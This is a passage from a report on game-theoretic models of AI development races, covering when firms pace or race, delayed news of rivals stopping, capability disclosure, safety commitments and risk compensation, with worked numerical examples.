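The two conditions differ by (1 − g)b, the growth that a racing firm loses because its rival races too. If a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profits, the chase would deter nothing and the two conditions would be the same.

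| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | One races and the other gives chase | One races and the other keeps pacing | Equilibrium under fixed plans | Equilibrium under reactive rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 | racing | racing |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 25.0 | racing | racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 14.3 | racing or pacing | pacing |

(The payoffs belong to the firm that races first, and the last two columns consider only the racing and pacing profiles.)

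Fudenberg and Koh's proofs confirm these results. In an extension where capabilities stay hidden until deployment, they show that if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)a, pacing is a best reply to a rival that paces no matter what happens. This covers every possible deviation, including racing for a while and then pausing.

If the hazard rises during the race, that condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the rising hazard described above, pacing is worth 16.7 and racing against a fixed path is worth 15.9, so pacing survives under fixed plans even though the effective hazard, 0.044, is below 0.05. A firm that races against a passive rival earns most of its extra profit late, when a rising hazard is most likely to have ended the game already.

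Racing is an equilibrium under fixed plans at any hazard. If one firm plans to race, the other would only lose profits by pausing, because the frontier would keep advancing without it and the danger would be no lower. At a hazard of 1 a year, both firms would expect to earn less than one year's profits by racing, compared with 16.7 years' profits from pacing, but neither could do better by changing only its own plan.

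A high hazard rules this out only if the firms' strategies must be optimal from every state, including states they never reach. Suppose one firm is a unit ahead and on the threshold, while the other races. The leader can pace for almost two years before its rival catches up, and then go back to racing. At a hazard of 0.06, this raises its payoff from 10.0 to about 10.2. Racing in every state is therefore not a best reply, although firms that start level and both race would never reach this position.

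The difference is large for someone who cares only about safety. At a hazard of 0.03, firms with fixed plans race and have a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years, while firms that follow the pacing profile have none.

### Why reacting helps here

When developers shared a pool or stock, reacting to each other made matters worse under the simplest rules, because when one behaved badly, a rival made up for some of the damage.

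In the race, a firm that speeds up makes its rival speed up as well. The rival races because it is behind, not to punish the first firm, and catching up can make the leader willing to slow down. But this response removes much of what the first firm hoped to gain. Speeds are therefore strategic complements near the pacing path, and the stock-building game also favoured reactive rules when efforts were complements.

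Reacting makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. At a hazard of 0.03, two firms that follow the racing profile do exactly as badly as two firms with fixed plans. Suppose a firm with a small lead expects the pacing profile, but its rival always races. If the leader slows down to let the rival catch up, it loses its lead and still ends up in a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of such a case, which uses different numbers, the leader would get 0.3396 from slowing down until its rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing at once. A firm that is unsure of its rival's rule therefore has reason to keep racing.

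### Strategies that depend on the past

Fudenberg and Koh also consider all subgame perfect equilibria, including history-dependent ones. A simple example is a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a, permanent pacing from the threshold is possible if and only if each firm values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every point along the way.

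This holds for a wide range of profit functions. With the exponential profits above, the condition is the same as for the pacing profile. Memory therefore doesn't widen the range of hazards at which level firms can pace forever, whereas in the shared pool it could replace overuse with an efficient outcome.

Memory can also make the firms richer and everyone less safe. If r plus a constant hazard is less than a, and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can take turns racing while the other waits, with any departure from the schedule setting off an endless race. The example narrowly fails the first condition, because 0.08 + 0.03 is more than 0.10. With a discount rate of 6 percent, the condition would hold, and an equilibrium of this kind would give each firm more than 50 years of current profit, compared with 25 from pacing. But the first turn takes the frontier over the threshold,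 so the firms accept a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, every subgame perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold is an endless race if the firms are impatient enough that r plus the effective hazard exceeds (a² + b²)/(a − b). In the example that fraction is 0.34, so the discount rate would have to be above 32 percent a year. More patient firms still can't pace forever at such a low hazard, but they might be able to avoid racing all the time.

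For higher hazards, Fudenberg and Koh derive a limit on how dangerous any subgame perfect equilibrium can be. It applies to firms that start level on the threshold, if r > a and g > 1/2. The argument runs as follows:

1. A firm can always get at least the value of joint racing by racing itself.
2. It can also pause. Its rival may then move ahead, and because a disaster would end the rival's profits too, the rival has its own reason to keep the frontier safe. The firm that paused benefits from this caution, which may guarantee it a higher payoff.
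3. If both firms can count on this higher payoff later, pausing now becomes more valuable. Repeating the argument raises the guarantee until it converges.
4. An equilibrium can't be so dangerous that the firms would get less than they can guarantee themselves. This limits the total hazard they can create by any date, and so the probability of disaster.

To see how strict the limit is, let g be 0.9 and r be 0.20, with a and b as before and a constant hazard. The racing profile stops being a Markov perfect equilibrium at a hazard of 0.01. But by an original calculation, the guarantee exceeds the value of endless racing only above a hazard of about 0.48 a year, which means a 38 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Between these two hazards, the argument doesn't exclude a history-dependent equilibrium in which firms that are level race forever.

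Even at a hazard of 1 a year, the limit only lowers the greatest possible chance of disaster within five years from 99.3 percent to 99.1 percent. The limit is this loose because it covers the case where the firms stay safe at first and create nearly all the danger towards the end of the period. The result is more useful as a proof that self-interest rules out the very worst outcomes than as an estimate of the risk.

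### Safety progress that nobody pays for

The model takes g as given. In reality, developers do much of the safety research themselves, and each may leave it to the others, as in the stock-building game. In the example, pacing at a hazard of 0.03 is no longer an equilibrium if free riding lowers g below 0.25.

However, pacing gives firms a reason to pay for safety research, because firms that pace can grow only as fast as safety allows. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of pacing rises from 16.7 to 17.9, while the value of racing from the threshold doesn't change if the hazard is constant. If a government got firms to pace, they might therefore be more willing to fund safety research, although each would still prefer the other to do it.

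The firms also know exactly where the threshold is. If they overestimated how much safety had progressed, they might believe they were pacing when they were actually above the threshold and exposed to the hazard.

### Development without direct costs

Fudenberg and Koh assume that developing faster costs nothing. Adding a cost makes pacing more attractive in itself. Suppose development at half speed takes half as much of a firm's profits as development at full speed. At a hazard of 0.01, racing together is worth more than pacing together when speed is free, but pacing together is worth more once full speed takes more than 29 percent of profits.

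But costs also make the chase less certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a follower always wants to catch up, partly because trying costs nothing. In the 1987 patent-race models, where effort is costly, the follower works less than the leader. If a rival would stop developing altogether, breaking away from pacing at a hazard of 0.03 would be worth 100 years of current profit, compared with 14.3 when the rival gives chase. Doraszelski's result is more encouraging because the follower eventually works harder than the leader, but it may work less than the leader early in the race, when the chase would be most useful as a deterrent.

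### More than two firms

With a third firm, one unresponsive rival can be enough to undermine pacing. Suppose each rival's progress lowers a firm's profits at a rate of 0.03, so that two rivals together do as much harm as the single rival did before. At a hazard of 0.03, a firm that breaks away gets 14.3 if both rivals follow and 18.2 if only one does, compared with 16.7 from pacing.

A third firm that never slows down is worse still, because it keeps the frontier moving whatever the others do. If all three start at the same level, the other two therefore gain nothing from pacing and will race as well. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but domestic firms that pace together may still face a foreign competitor that doesn't.

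### A disaster that costs firms only their profits

Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took account of some of the losses to society, but the amount needed can be large. At a hazard of 0.01, racing is worth 20 years of current profit to each firm and pacing is worth 16.7. If each firm also had to pay a fixed sum in the event of a disaster, a racing firm's expected discounted payment would be 11 percent of that sum. Pacing together would then be worth more than racing together only if the sum exceeded 30 years of current profit.

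A hazard of 1 percent a year is low from the firms' point of view, but it exposes everyone else to a 9.5 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Letting the firms observe each other doesn't help in this region, because both prefer racing together to pacing together. A government that wants them to pace would have to limit their speed directly or change what they stand to gain and lose. Making firms liable for a disaster is unlikely to be enough, since one that ends a firm's profits may also leave it unable to pay damages.

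## Seeing rivals late, and doubting their intentions

In the capability race, two firms could pace because each expected that if it sped up, its rival would notice and speed up too. But real developers know which models a rival has released and often don't know what it is training. They may also doubt that the rival would slow down even if they did.

A developer that sees nothing of its rival can react only to its own position, which it could have worked out in advance. Its reactive rule then reduces to a fixed plan, unless the developer gets news about the safety problem itself.

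When developers see the safety stock only some of the time, the result falls between those of full visibility and fixed plans. In the two-quarter game from the first section, if there is an even chance that they will see the stock after the first quarter, the final stock is 51.1 by this report's own calculation, compared with 50 when they always see it and 52 under fixed plans. Poor visibility helps here because rivals can't slack in response to early effort they don't see. It does harm in a capability race, where a firm that speeds up unseen won't be chased and so has less reason to hold back.

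### A lead built in secret

In an extension of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm deploys a new model only after a fixed lag of L years. Until then, the model earns nothing, endangers nobody and stays invisible to the rival. Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race:

1. For the first L years, its rival sees nothing. The firm's own profits don't change either, since its faster models aren't out yet.
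2. The firm then deploys the first of these models. Its rival notices and starts racing too, but the rival's own faster models take another L years to come out.
3. By then, the first firm has a lead of L(1 − g) in deployed capability, where g is the speed of safety progress. Both firms race from then on, so it keeps this lead until disaster strikes.

With the previous section's numbers and a hazard of 0.03 a year, secret racing is worth 25 − 10.7e^(−0.04L) years of current profit, counted from the first faster deployment, where L is the lag in years. Without a lag, this is 14.3, the payoff from racing against a rival that responds by racing at once. As the lag grows, it approaches 25, the payoff against a rival that follows a fixed plan. Pacing is worth 16.7, so it can be sustained if the lag is at most 6.3 years.

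Fudenberg and Koh prove that this pattern holds generally. If the hazard is too low to make pacing an equilibrium without a lag, pacing isn't an equilibrium at any lag. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)a, where a is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag. Between these levels, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if the lag is no longer than a cutoff, the lag at which secret racing and pacing are worth the same to a firm. Racing together is an equilibrium at every lag.

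| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.02 | none |
| 0.021 | 7 months |
| 0.025 | 2.9 years |
| 0.03 | 6.3 years |
| 0.04 | 16 years |
| 0.05 or more | any |

(These cutoffs are original calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formula.)

Most of these lags are far longer than a developer would keep a finished model to itself. But the example assumes that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by only about 10 percent. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the cutoff would fall from 6.3 years to 7.5 months, and whether pacing survives could depend on an ordinary release schedule.

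The assumption that hidden models are harmless matters too. If a model is already dangerous while its developer tests it internally, a firm that cheats takes on risk before it earns anything extra, so it has less reason to cheat. But its rival faces that risk without knowing about it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an evaluator embedded in the company. Rivals then learn of that progress sooner, without anyone having to release a model earlier.

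### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement would be so hard to get.

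Each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops, and it can't restart. Profits depend on the two firms' capabilities much as in the pacing model, and a disaster again ends those profits. While either firm is developing, both face a hazard that depends on the more advanced firm's capability and never falls as that capability grows. Once both have stopped, there is no hazard, and they keep earning profits.

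Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The race then can't go beyond a ceiling, the level at which a firm would no longer gain from going further even if its rival stayed at that level. A firm whose rival has already stopped will stop at the ceiling. If both firms are still developing when they reach it, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Both firms prefer that outcome to continuing, so neither goes further.

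For example, suppose profits depend on capability as in the previous section, and the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent. Even with perfect visibility, the firms continue until they reach the ceiling at a hazard of 0.10, which takes 8.0 years, with a 33 percent chance of disaster by then. Both would prefer to stop at a hazard of 0.04, after 3.5 years and with a 9.5 percent chance of disaster, and they would do so if they could bind themselves jointly.

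Fixed plans can be worse still. If the firms choose their stopping dates in advance and see nothing afterwards, any common date from 8.0 years onwards is an equilibrium. Never stopping is also an equilibrium, as racing was under fixed plans in the pacing model. In this example, seeing a rival stop is valuable because it rules out every outcome beyond the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on two strong assumptions:

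- Stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, threats to resume might support races beyond the ceiling, or stops well before it.
- Stopping ends the danger. If a lasting hazard remained after both firms had stopped, only its *growth* would give them a reason to stop. A severe but constant hazard would not, since they would bear it either way and would have little future profit left to protect.

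### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps developing, so the firm that stopped falls further behind and the danger continues. Having heard nothing, the rival can't tell whether the other firm is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for a constant hazard h that is higher than a, so that both firms would do best to stop immediately. As before, b measures the harm from a rival's progress and r is the discount rate. If news arrives at a rate below ra/(h − a + b), never stopping is an equilibrium, and so is stopping together. Above that rate, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

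In their numerical example, r = 0.1, h = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. If these are yearly rates, the critical average delay is 15 years, so even very slow news is fast enough. (The paper also assumes that r exceeds a − b, which these numbers violate, but the payoffs used here are finite anyway.)

Even when news is fast, each firm would rather have the other stop first. A firm that holds out gains only what it can earn before news of its rival's stop arrives, while every month it holds out exposes both to disaster. So neither holds out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows over time, news is fast enough, and a further condition holds, the race goes past the ceiling by an expected amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in news.

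### Three zones of trust

The last result assumes that both firms are certain to respond sensibly to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. This type could represent a firm whose leaders don't believe in the danger. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, meaning that the rival would stop when stopping is in its interest.

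With the same numbers and an average delay of three years, their formulas give three zones:

- *Low trust, below 7.5 percent.* In every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are in fact rational.
- *Medium trust, from 7.5 to 24 percent.* There is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once, and another in which nobody ever stops.
- *High trust, above 24 percent.* A firm would now gain by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears the news. Stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit in every equilibrium. At 50 percent trust, this limit is 10 percent.

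These thresholds are low because racing is so bad in the example. At a hazard of 1 a year, racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit and stopping together is worth 10, so even a small chance that the rival will stop makes stopping worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.6, the two thresholds rise to 38 and 50 percent, because firms that think the race is less dangerous need more confidence that their rival will stop before they stop themselves.

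Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09, or trust of 8.3 percent. The table gives a firm's expected payoff at that level of trust from four courses of action, in years of current profit. The first two assume that a rational rival stops at once, and the third assumes that it stops when it hears the news.

| Average delay of news | Stop at once, together | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
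|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news ever | 1.51 | 1.22 | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

1. *At a delay of three years*, waiting for proof is a bad idea. If the rival has stopped, the firm goes on creating danger for years before it finds out. It does better to stop at once, so rational firms can stop together.
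2. *At a delay of one year*, waiting is more attractive. It costs less if the rival has stopped, and it saves the firm from having stopped for nothing if the rival never will. But if both firms wait, there is no stop for either to hear about. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race until disaster.
3. *At a delay of three months*, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first beats racing. One firm can now lead and the other follow.

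The first change happens when the average delay falls below 2.3 years, and the second when it falls below about 7 months.

Fast news doesn't restore the same equilibrium, though. Each firm would still rather wait for proof than stop at the same time as its rival, so they stop one after the other. With a delay of three months and a hazard of 1 a year, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster before the second firm hears that the first has stopped. Two rational firms that stopped together would have faced no danger. The firms may also never stop. At this level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 56 percent with a three-month delay, and 30 percent even when news is instant.

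In the top row of the table, firms see nothing, so they can't react. They can still agree on a date and keep to it, and at this level of trust, rational firms would. A fixed plan with no monitoring can therefore do better than a reactive rule with moderately good monitoring. This suggests that inspectors could tell a developer about its rival only after the developer had itself stopped, so that it would gain no information by waiting.

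### Knowing how strong a rival is

Another reason to doubt that openness helps is that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know one another's capabilities, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalise the 2016 model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and show when this is true.

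Each competitor has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which it can't change later. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. In the original model, the competitor with the higher performance always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity is the share of the prize a competitor loses if its rival succeeds instead, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

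To see how information matters, let two developers have capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, with an enmity of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

- If neither developer knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, and there is no danger.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak developers take big risks, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent.
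- If both capabilities are public, the weaker developer has nothing to lose and gives up all safety. The stronger one must then cut its own safety until it is only just ahead. With a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.2. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42 percent.

(The published condition for when public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones has a cube where a square belongs. As printed, it would wrongly exclude this example.)

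Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the better performer doesn't always win a real race. In their version, the odds of winning are e^(mk), where k is the lead in performance and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, the outcome is pure luck. At m = 6, the leader wins 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95 percent of the time with a lead of 0.5. In their main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if m is above about 6, and safer below that.

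The effect of publishing capabilities depends on how close competitors turn out to be. If they are far apart, they relax, because the weaker one has little chance and the stronger one needn't hurry. If they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. When a small lead is less decisive, close competitors gain much less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Competitors that know only their own capability adjust less, because a weak one still hopes to face a weaker rival.

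An early draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) suggests that how decisive a lead in AI would be depends on where progress comes from. If developers only need to scale up known methods, the one with more resources can be fairly sure of winning, but luck matters more if they still have to find the right algorithm.

The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, because each competitor then relies partly on the other's caution. In the example above, if both developers' safety counted equally, the chance of disaster with no information would rise from 0 to 50 percent. Equal weighting fits AI developers better than the original assumption does, because they all run powerful models.

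Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical races, including the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the buildup to this false belief. However, the United States learned the truth in 1961 and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after the mistake had been corrected. The theory therefore explains how this race began much better than why it continued.

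### What to reveal, and when

Being level with a rival is the most dangerous position in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but the best one from which to start pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's. The difference comes from what competitors see and whether they can respond to it. In the older model, they learn how strong a rival is before making their only choice. Neither can respond if the other cuts corners, so knowing that the race is close only makes cutting corners more tempting. In the pacing model, they can see and respond to a rival's actions, so a firm that speeds up loses much of its advantage.

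When developers build a common stock of safety, a developer that sees the stock growing tends to contribute less. Being able to see when a rival stops makes it safer to stop first, but also more tempting to wait for the rival to stop.

| What developers can see | When they see it | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's capability | Before a single choice of safety | Higher if they are close and a small lead is decisive, often lower otherwise |
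| A rival's development speed | Soon enough to respond | Lower at intermediate hazards, if they expect each other to pace |
| That a rival has stopped | After a delay | Depends on trust, and can rise before it falls as news gets faster |
| The common safety stock | Continuously | Higher under the simplest reactive rules |

It may therefore be better for monitors to report whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace than to publish how far each has got. A monitor could confirm within days that a developer had not sped up, without describing its unreleased models. Some information about developers' positions would still get out, because a developer that is behind has to know when it has caught up, and a rival's pace over time reveals a good deal about its position.

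Monitoring may not have to be perfect either. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a deal in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops competing for the most powerful technology. It reports that such deals can hold even if neither side can fully verify what the other is doing. The leader can tolerate a little cheating, and the chance to cheat a little may even persuade a laggard to sign. The size of the lead matters more. In one example, a deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because the laggard would rather race if the lead is one, and the leader no longer needs the deal if it is three.

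Stafford and Trager argue that cheating on a large scale would be hard to hide, because it takes new staff and equipment. That is plausible for a laggard that has agreed to do no research. It is less reassuring for two frontier developers that have agreed to pace, since both already have the staff and computers to race, so observers would have to see how the developers use them.

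## Public commitments that rivals are free to answer

Developers that see each other's choices late, or never, can't respond to them in time. Suppose instead that one developer makes a binding public promise that every rival sees and believes. The promise's effect on safety then depends on how the rivals respond. In the two-quarter game from the first section, developer 1 promised to do very little safety work, and developer 2 made up two thirds of the difference. Some models of AI races predict the opposite response, in which a promise of caution makes rivals more cautious too.

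### When caution spreads

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but delays the firm and makes it less likely to reach AGI first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

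A small model of a race built on these assumptions shows how this can happen. Its formulas and numbers are original to this report. A few firms split the industry's resources equally, and each puts a fraction x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If the whole industry put everything into speed, AGI would take a year on average. The first firm to reach AGI causes doom with probability x/5, which is 20 percent if it puts nothing into safety. If doom occurs, every firm loses 4. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize of 1. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

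Let V be what a firm expects to get from the whole race. A little more speed makes it more likely that the firm finishes the race now. After allowing for the extra danger, this is worth 1 − 2x at the margin, but it ends a race that is worth V. The firm therefore speeds up until 1 − 2x = V, which gives

x = (1 − V)/2.

A firm hurries less when it expects more from the race. If a rival slows down and spends more on safety, the firm is more likely to win and less likely to suffer a catastrophe caused by the rival. This raises V, the value the firm expects from the race, so the firm slows down too.

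Suppose two firms are racing and each puts 46 percent of its resources into speed. If firm 1 can commit to a different share before firm 2 chooses, its best choice is 29 percent. Firm 2 responds by cutting its own share to 39 percent, and the chance of doom when AGI arrives falls from 9.2 to 6.9 percent.

Firm 1's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.11, but firm 2's rises to 0.22. Each firm would therefore like the other to make the promise, and both may wait. The promise must also be binding, because once firm 2 has settled on 39 percent, firm 1 would rather go back up to 43. The firms would do better still if they maximised their joint payoff. Each would then put 12 percent into speed, and the chance of doom would be 2.5 percent.

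### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and doom becomes more likely. They also identify a critical market size. Below it, firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The small race has the same pattern:

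| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Average time to AGI | Chance of doom on arrival | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5.6 years | 3.6% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 46% | 2.2 years | 9.2% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 58% | 1.7 years | 11.5% | −0.15 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 years | 13.4% | −0.34 |

Every firm expects a loss once the number of firms exceeds 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from doom, which comes to 2.25 here. Three firms are enough if each would lose more from doom than it would gain from the prize.

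According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda argues that firms stay in the race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In the race with three firms, if one stopped developing while the other two continued, its expected payoff would fall from −0.15 to −0.41. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this gives firms a selfish reason to support industry-wide rules, since common limits reduce the pressure on each of them to give up safety.

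*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a real-options model, which treats investment as an option that a firm chooses when to use. Under some conditions, firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the paper concludes that even an existential risk would not restrain them. This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a high enough hazard makes firms slow down. The results probably differ because the firms in *Strategic Preemption* compete for a decisive advantage that only one can have, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete with no end point and want to keep earning profits.

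The critical size also matters for policies other than promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises it when the number is above. In the small race, doubling a lone firm's resources lowers the chance of doom from 3.6 to 2.7 percent, while doubling them for three firms raises it slightly, from 11.5 to 11.6 percent. More resources bring the outcome nearer, so firms discount it less. This gives a firm more to protect if it expects a gain and less if it expects a loss.

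Above the cutoff, rivals don't always welcome another firm's restraint. Suppose a fourth firm, as well funded as the other three but extremely careful, joins them. If it puts less than about 9 percent of its resources into speed, its rivals would prefer it to go faster, because they expect the race to leave them worse off and would like someone careful to finish it. If it does speed up, their expected payoff rises and they slow down a little.

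This fits the paper's finding that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. Suppose a large public project joins the race between three firms. It is almost as fast as one of them and has a 1 percent chance of causing doom if it wins. The overall chance of doom then falls from 11.5 to 8.8 percent. The private firms cut their spending on speed only from 58 to 56 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the chance that the public project wins.

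Rivals follow a promise of caution if it raises what they expect to get from the race. This result also depends on the fixed budget, because whatever a firm takes from speed goes into safety. A firm that promised only to slow down, and moved the resources to unrelated products, would improve its rivals' odds of winning without otherwise protecting them.

### When others make up the difference

Some companies that respond to an AI developer build on its work instead of racing against it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist that develops a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The generalist chooses its level of safety first, and the specialist can then add more. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

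In the simplest version of the model, the companies choose only safety. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which they split equally, and adding y units costs a company y². An extra unit always brings the specialist 2 in revenue, so it adds 1 unit however much the generalist has already added. The generalist also adds 1, so final safety is 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

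Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6. The product is already safer than that, but the generalist can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. The generalist saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.8 in revenue. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6, and the specialist's profit falls from 3 to 0.64. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe.

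Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules for specialists can backfire like this in a wide range of settings. The proof assumes that, without regulation, the generalist would invest in safety and the specialist would profit. In a numerical example with three specialists, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialists makes two of the three products less safe.

Requirements for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach 2 and the specialist 4, each adds 2 units. Final safety doubles, and each company earns 4 instead of 3. Neither would do this alone, because it would pay the full cost of its extra work and get half the revenue. The regulation acts as a joint commitment that both companies would want. If the regulator imposed only the specialist's minimum of 4, the product would still reach 4, but the generalist would do just enough to keep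 the specialist in business and would take all the profit.

Whether the commitment backfires depends on what the specialist must deliver. If it must add a fixed *amount* of safety, the generalist's own work still makes the product safer. If it must reach a fixed *result*, it has to make up for whatever the generalist leaves out, unit for unit. A developer that promises to bring a shared system up to some standard, regardless of the system's initial state, therefore gives other developers a reason to do less safety work themselves.

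*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar supply chain in which the client firms also compete with each other. A model provider first invests in safety, for example by collecting data for safety training. It then negotiates fees with the clients, which collect more data themselves before competing for customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings.

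A client's accident risk depends on its own data plus a contribution from the provider's data. Tsoy's formulas imply that if the client pays a flat subscription and would collect some data anyway, it reduces its own collection by exactly the amount the provider contributes. The two firms' efforts are strategic substitutes, but the provider can't rely on being paid for its own. It may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it doesn't receive all the benefit its work brings to others.

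Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect. Minimum safety levels for the provider or the clients lead to more safety investment, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to the absence of direct models of competition and bargaining. (Laufer and colleagues do have the companies bargain over revenue, but they treat competition between specialists less fully.)

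Competition between clients generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. An accident raises the costs of the firm that has it, so a safer firm can take customers from its rivals. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and this result wouldn't carry over to them, because a firm that prevents a catastrophe gains no advantage over competitors that would have suffered equally.

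### When more safety leads to more risk

A developer might promise to publish its safety research. The research would make rivals' systems safer at any given level of performance, but it may also encourage rivals to use more powerful systems. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) calls this response risk compensation and analyses it in a race between two states.

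Each state's technical knowledge grows at random. In every period, each state can use the technology now, wait until it understands the technology better, or use a less capable version that it already understands. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Enmity again measures how much a state minds the other winning.

This original example considers one state and holds its rival's behaviour fixed. The state can use a careful version, with a 40 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of disaster, or a bold version, with a 60 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by 1 at low enmity and by 2 at high enmity, while a disaster lowers it by 2. A discovery then halves the chance of disaster for both versions.

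| Enmity | Choice before the discovery | Chance of disaster | Choice after the discovery | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | careful | 2% | bold | 10% |
| High | bold | 20% | bold | 10% |

When enmity is low, the discovery makes the bold version safe enough to be worth using, so the state starts using it and disaster becomes five times as likely. When enmity is high, the state was already using the bold version, so the discovery only makes it safer.

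Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Safety improvements can raise total risk as long as competitors still have riskier versions to move up to. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always help, and this point comes sooner when enmity is higher. Higher enmity itself never makes a disaster less likely.

Their model also suggests that a leader should think about who would benefit from its restraint. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, it uses a risky version only if it catches up, so letting it catch up makes a disaster more likely. But a capable laggard with high enmity will cut corners while it is behind, and the danger falls if it draws level. The model describes states that want a decisive military or political advantage, so it fits companies less well.

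### Fixing safety and leaving speed free

AI companies may find it easier to promise a share of their compute to safety than to limit how fast they develop AI. Such a promise is only a partial commitment, because both the developer and its rivals remain free to change their speed.

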